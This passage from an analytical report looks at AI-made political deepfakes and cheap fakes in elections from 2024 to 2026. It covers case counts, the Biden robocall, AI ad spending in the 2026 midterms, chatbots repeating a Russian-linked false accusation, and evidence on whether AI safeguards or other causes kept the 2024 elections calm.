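X's restrictions were also too narrow to prevent much political deception. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in Grok's images from late December, about a third of them politicians. A rule against showing real people in revealing clothing does not cover fakes of fully dressed politicians.

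## What happened in the elections of 2024 to 2026

The number of political fakes indicates harm much less reliably than the number of sexual deepfakes does, but the known cases still show what people used AI for and whether they needed AI to do it.

### The known cases of 2024

The best-known count is in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in a database of AI-made political content that WIRED magazine compiled during the 2024 elections worldwide. They classed a case as deceptive if its maker apparently wanted people to believe something false, such as that a candidate had said something they never said. They did not class satire, chatbot errors or campaigns' open use of AI as deceptive.

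Thirty-nine of the 78 cases were deceptive. Four of these were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Without them, 35 of the 74 cases that concerned politics were deceptive, or 47%. Among the 39 cases that were not deceptive, the most common use was campaigning. A rule against cloning any candidate's voice would also have stopped a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis and used a clone of it to read his typed messages to voters.

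Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. No item would have cost more than a few hundred dollars, and one video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. Ordinary editing can be just as misleading. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, and someone cut the word "not" from a statement by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

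Such "cheap fakes" were far more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found them seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to one. Even at seven to one, AI-made items are only an eighth of the total, so a perfect safeguard on every AI tool would not have prevented most of the fakes.

The cost estimates are less conclusive. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would deter someone acting on impulse, and a forger without AI also needs time and a willing accomplice. The database also includes only fakes that were published and noticed. It has no entry for a picture that ChatGPT refused to draw, so the 78 cases cannot show how many others the safeguards prevented.

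Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many entries may be missing. They cite a German Marshall Fund list, started in September 2023, that has 133 entries, which is still a small number for a worldwide election year.

### A fake call from President Biden

The most notorious fake of 2024 was a phone call to New Hampshire voters in January, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. According to PolitiFact, the magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

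The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls in the United States, fined the consultant $6 million. State prosecutors also brought 13 felony charges, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025.

A voice-cloning tool that blocked imitations of the president would have made the calls harder to produce, though perhaps not by much. The calls played a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made. Hiring one might have raised the price of the recording from $1 to a few hundred dollars, still far less than the fine.

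PolitiFact notes that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The fine may have deterred others, or they may have doubted that the trick worked. The robocall's effect on turnout is unknown, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally.

### Britain's general election

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. Its totals are not comparable with WIRED's because it counted only items that had spread widely.

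Verdict describes a widely shared British video that looked like a deepfake but was genuine. In it, the Labour politician Rachael Maskell told a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. The words did not seem to match her lip movements, and the BBC logo appeared to wobble. Maskell had given the speech at a rally for refugees in 2015, and people were sharing the video in 2024 as if it were new. No AI safeguard could have prevented this, because the only false thing about the video was its date. Like the hired actor in WIRED's database, it shows how easily a count of deepfakes can include something made without AI.

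Before Bangladesh's election of January 2024, a pro-government news site posted a video in which an invented news anchor accused American diplomats of interfering. Ingram, in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, says the video's makers used HeyGen, a commercial video generator that costs as little as $24 a month. The governing party won an overwhelming majority, but it is unclear whether the video helped.

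### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, American campaigns were using AI on a much larger scale than in 2024, and mostly in their own names. The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 ads using AI by May 2026 and at least 164 by early September. The researchers found them by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and watching for AI visuals in the advertising they already monitored.

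By October 2026, more than $137 million had been spent on 220 AI-generated political ads, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the final total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads.

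The growth is too large to come only from more thorough searching, but the exact multiple is unreliable. The Wesleyan team first reported on this kind of coding in May 2026, so it may have searched less thoroughly in 2024. Its 2026 total is also too low. In *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the project's co-director Michael Franz says the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses, because federal law and many states do not require labels.

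AI-made ads were still a small part of the campaign. Spending on all political advertising had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $187 million is less than 2.7% of that.

The $187 million doesn't measure deception either. One ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed an AI-made version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, speaking into the camera. Talarico never filmed the video, but The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the words came from posts he had written years earlier and that a small line in the corner read "AI-generated". Xinhua describes another ad that went much further, showing the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". In June, *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero,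 2026) found that AI-made ads from a conservative nonprofit group had distorted Talarico's words and positions.

More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to a report cited in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The AI companies' safeguards may have limited casual users, but they did not stop well-funded campaigns from airing invented scenes of their opponents.

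*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), an early post-election assessment, deals mainly with a different question, how well chatbots inform voters. The research it summarises was presented at a conference days before election day, so it could not measure effects on the result. An audit of chatbots and AI search summaries found that answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish.

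### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online in which a man claiming to be Talarico's former student accused the candidate of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real former student said the man in the video was someone else.

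Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, the Russian network also known as CopyCop. In 2024, the group spread a very similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked popular AI tools about sexual abuse accusations against Talarico. Three repeated the false accusations: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's chatbot Gemini, and AI Overview, the summary Google shows with its search results. The pages AI Overview cited did not mention them. Microsoft and Google had announced election safeguards the month before.

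The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a "data void". When a story is new, there may be no reliable article about it, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mostly material from the people spreading it. This explanation fits the Brennan Center's tests, in which six chatbots declined to endorse election conspiracy theories that journalists had spent years debunking. It also makes NPR's test, in which chatbots corrected a fresh Russian claim about a Ukrainian monastery, less reassuring.

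The search summary may have mattered more than the chatbots. In a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome, only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Xinhua reports that in a survey for a political consultants' association, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. The survey questions differed, but people see a summary without choosing to consult a chatbot. It is unknown how many of them searched for the accusation against Talarico.

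Most safeguards on image and video generators would have had difficulty stopping this fake, even if Storm-1516 had used a mainstream tool. The lie was in the script, and the man in the video was not a politician, so a filter against candidates' likenesses would not have caught it. The network could also have made the video without AI, as it had already used a real person to play the shop employee in its story about Ukraine's first lady and Cartier. A chatbot that warned users when it had found only thin or doubtful sources would have helped more here.

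NewsGuard also keeps a 2026 Elections False Claims Tracker. It lists false claims whether or not anyone used AI to make or spread them, so its total is not a count of AI misuse. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian disinformation exploiting the names of trusted news outlets rose 850% in one year, but that figure does not measure AI misuse either.

### Did safeguards keep 2024 calm?

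Capable AI tools were widely available in 2024, but their developers had restricted them, and no fake is known to have changed the result of a national election. Frazier and others infer that the restrictions were part of the reason.

The calm elections of 2024 are stronger evidence that the safeguards worked if calm was unlikely without them. Someone might start out 50% confident that the safeguards work and think that working safeguards would make a calm election 90% likely. If useless safeguards would have left only a 20% chance of calm, a calm election should raise that confidence to 82%. If they would have left an 80% chance, confidence should rise only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show why each good rival explanation weakens the evidence for the safeguards, since it raises the chance that 2024 would have been calm anyway.

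The best-supported rival explanation is that voters are hard to persuade. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. If professional advertising has so little effect, most fakes probably have little effect too, whether or not AI models refuse requests to make them.

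This argument applies better to attempts to change minds than to other kinds of deception. A false notice that a polling place has closed can work if people believe it for just a day, even if it changes no one's politics. Average effects across ordinary campaigns also provide little evidence about the effect of a shocking accusation that arrives after voting has begun.

A second possibility is that demand for fakes was low. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people look for information that fits their existing views, so false stories mainly reach partisans who already agree with them. More fakes then compete for the same limited attention, and crude ones are good enough. The security researcher Bruce Schneier broadly agrees. His *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* describes sharing such material as a way for people to show their political views.

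The people who make political content may also have reasons to avoid deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which is not the DC Weekly study of the same title, found that influencers and political consultants tended to use AI in obvious or flattering ways, because hidden attacks could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. The many AI attack ads in 2026 suggest that this restraint had weakened by then, at least in the United States.

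Politicians' own falsehoods may have crowded out AI fakes, which attracted little notice. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the 2024 campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes. *Don't Panic Yet* also argues that politicians' willingness to lie matters much more than AI. AI fakes can still do harm, even when other lies do more.

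Social media platforms may also have removed fakes before they spread. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that cooperation between platforms and officials had weakened. If that cooperation protected the 2024 elections, 2026 should have been worse. The Talarico video's large audience is consistent with that, but one successful video is weak evidence of a change, because Storm-1516's sites and stories had also drawn tens of millions of views in 2024, by NewsGuard's estimate.

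Finally, some harm may have gone unmeasured. Journalists and fact-checkers mostly find public posts and are much less likely to see messages in private groups. Some harms would not appear in election results. The researcher Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring hostility between parties and at fixing misleading ideas of the candidates in people's minds.

Models without effective safeguards offer a partial test of whether safeguards prevented misuse in these elections. Meta's LLaMA language model became openly available in 2023, and people who ran it themselves could remove any refusals. Kapoor and Narayanan know of no large-scale voter persuasion traced to it. Something other than refusals must explain that, whether it was the difficulty of persuading voters, low demand or poor detection. The image generator StarryAI blocked none of the election prompts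 that Greene and colleagues sent in 2024, but it did not become well known as a source of election fakes.

The calm of 2024 is therefore poor evidence that safeguards worked. It is equally poor evidence that they failed, since several of these causes could have operated together. Telling them apart would take data that researchers mostly do not have:

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find if it is right |
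|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Many people sought deceptive fakes, most were blocked, and few of those got one elsewhere |
| Persuasion is hard | Voters who saw convincing fakes voted much like similar voters who did not |
| Demand was low | Few people asked for deceptive fakes, even from tools that refuse nothing |
| Politicians' falsehoods mattered more | The false claims that most people believed began in speeches and interviews, without AI |
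| Platforms intervened | Fakes reached far more people on platforms that were slow to remove them |
| Harm went unmeasured | Random samples of private messages and calls contained many fakes missing from public lists |

Data on the requests made to an image generator that refuses nothing would be especially useful. If few of its users asked for election fakes, the large companies' refusals probably had little to prevent. Many such requests would rule out low demand, but researchers would still have to find out whether the resulting pictures reached anyone.

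The first row of the table is the hardest to establish. AI companies could use their own records to check whether blocked users later got a similar picture from the same service, but not what those users did elsewhere.

### Lower trust and real evidence dismissed as fake

Some people who worry about AI fakes reply that the main damage doesn't show up in election results. Voters who know that anyone can fake a video may stop trusting real ones. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then dismiss it as AI-made, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AI changed the 2024 elections, still list this among AI's real dangers.

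Experimental evidence for the liar's dividend is mixed. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real politicians' scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a report misinformation won back some support, more than apologising or staying silent did. The false claims worked mainly against written reports and were largely ineffective against video. They did not lower people's general trust in the media.

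The result for video may not last. Most participants had little experience with convincing AI-made video, so they had good reason to trust what they saw. The dividend could be larger if the experiment were repeated now.

In a British experiment reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to fool them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. The researchers asked about trust immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasted or grew with repeated exposure.

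Neither experiment measured trust during an actual election. Bode and Groome describe survey results in which election officials said they worry about AI content undermining confidence in the process, but these do not show that voters' confidence fell. A drop in trust would also be hard to attribute to fakes, because party loyalty and candidates' accusations of fraud affect trust too. *Don't Panic Yet* adds that alarming talk about AI could lower trust and satisfaction with democracy, so a widely publicised warning might cause some of the damage that people attribute to fakes.

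A better measure would be to show voters a mix of real and fake recordings several times during a campaign and track how many of the real ones they reject. If people caught more fakes only because they had begun to doubt everything, they would also reject more of the real ones. Comparing people who had seen a well-known deepfake with similar people who had not would help separate the deepfake's effect from a general decline in trust.

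Safeguards on image generators can only partly prevent politicians from dismissing genuine recordings as fake. A politician can make that claim regardless of what AI tools allow, and it is plausible as long as at least one tool would produce such a recording. Provenance metadata from cameras would help more if most devices added it, because it is evidence that a recording is genuine.
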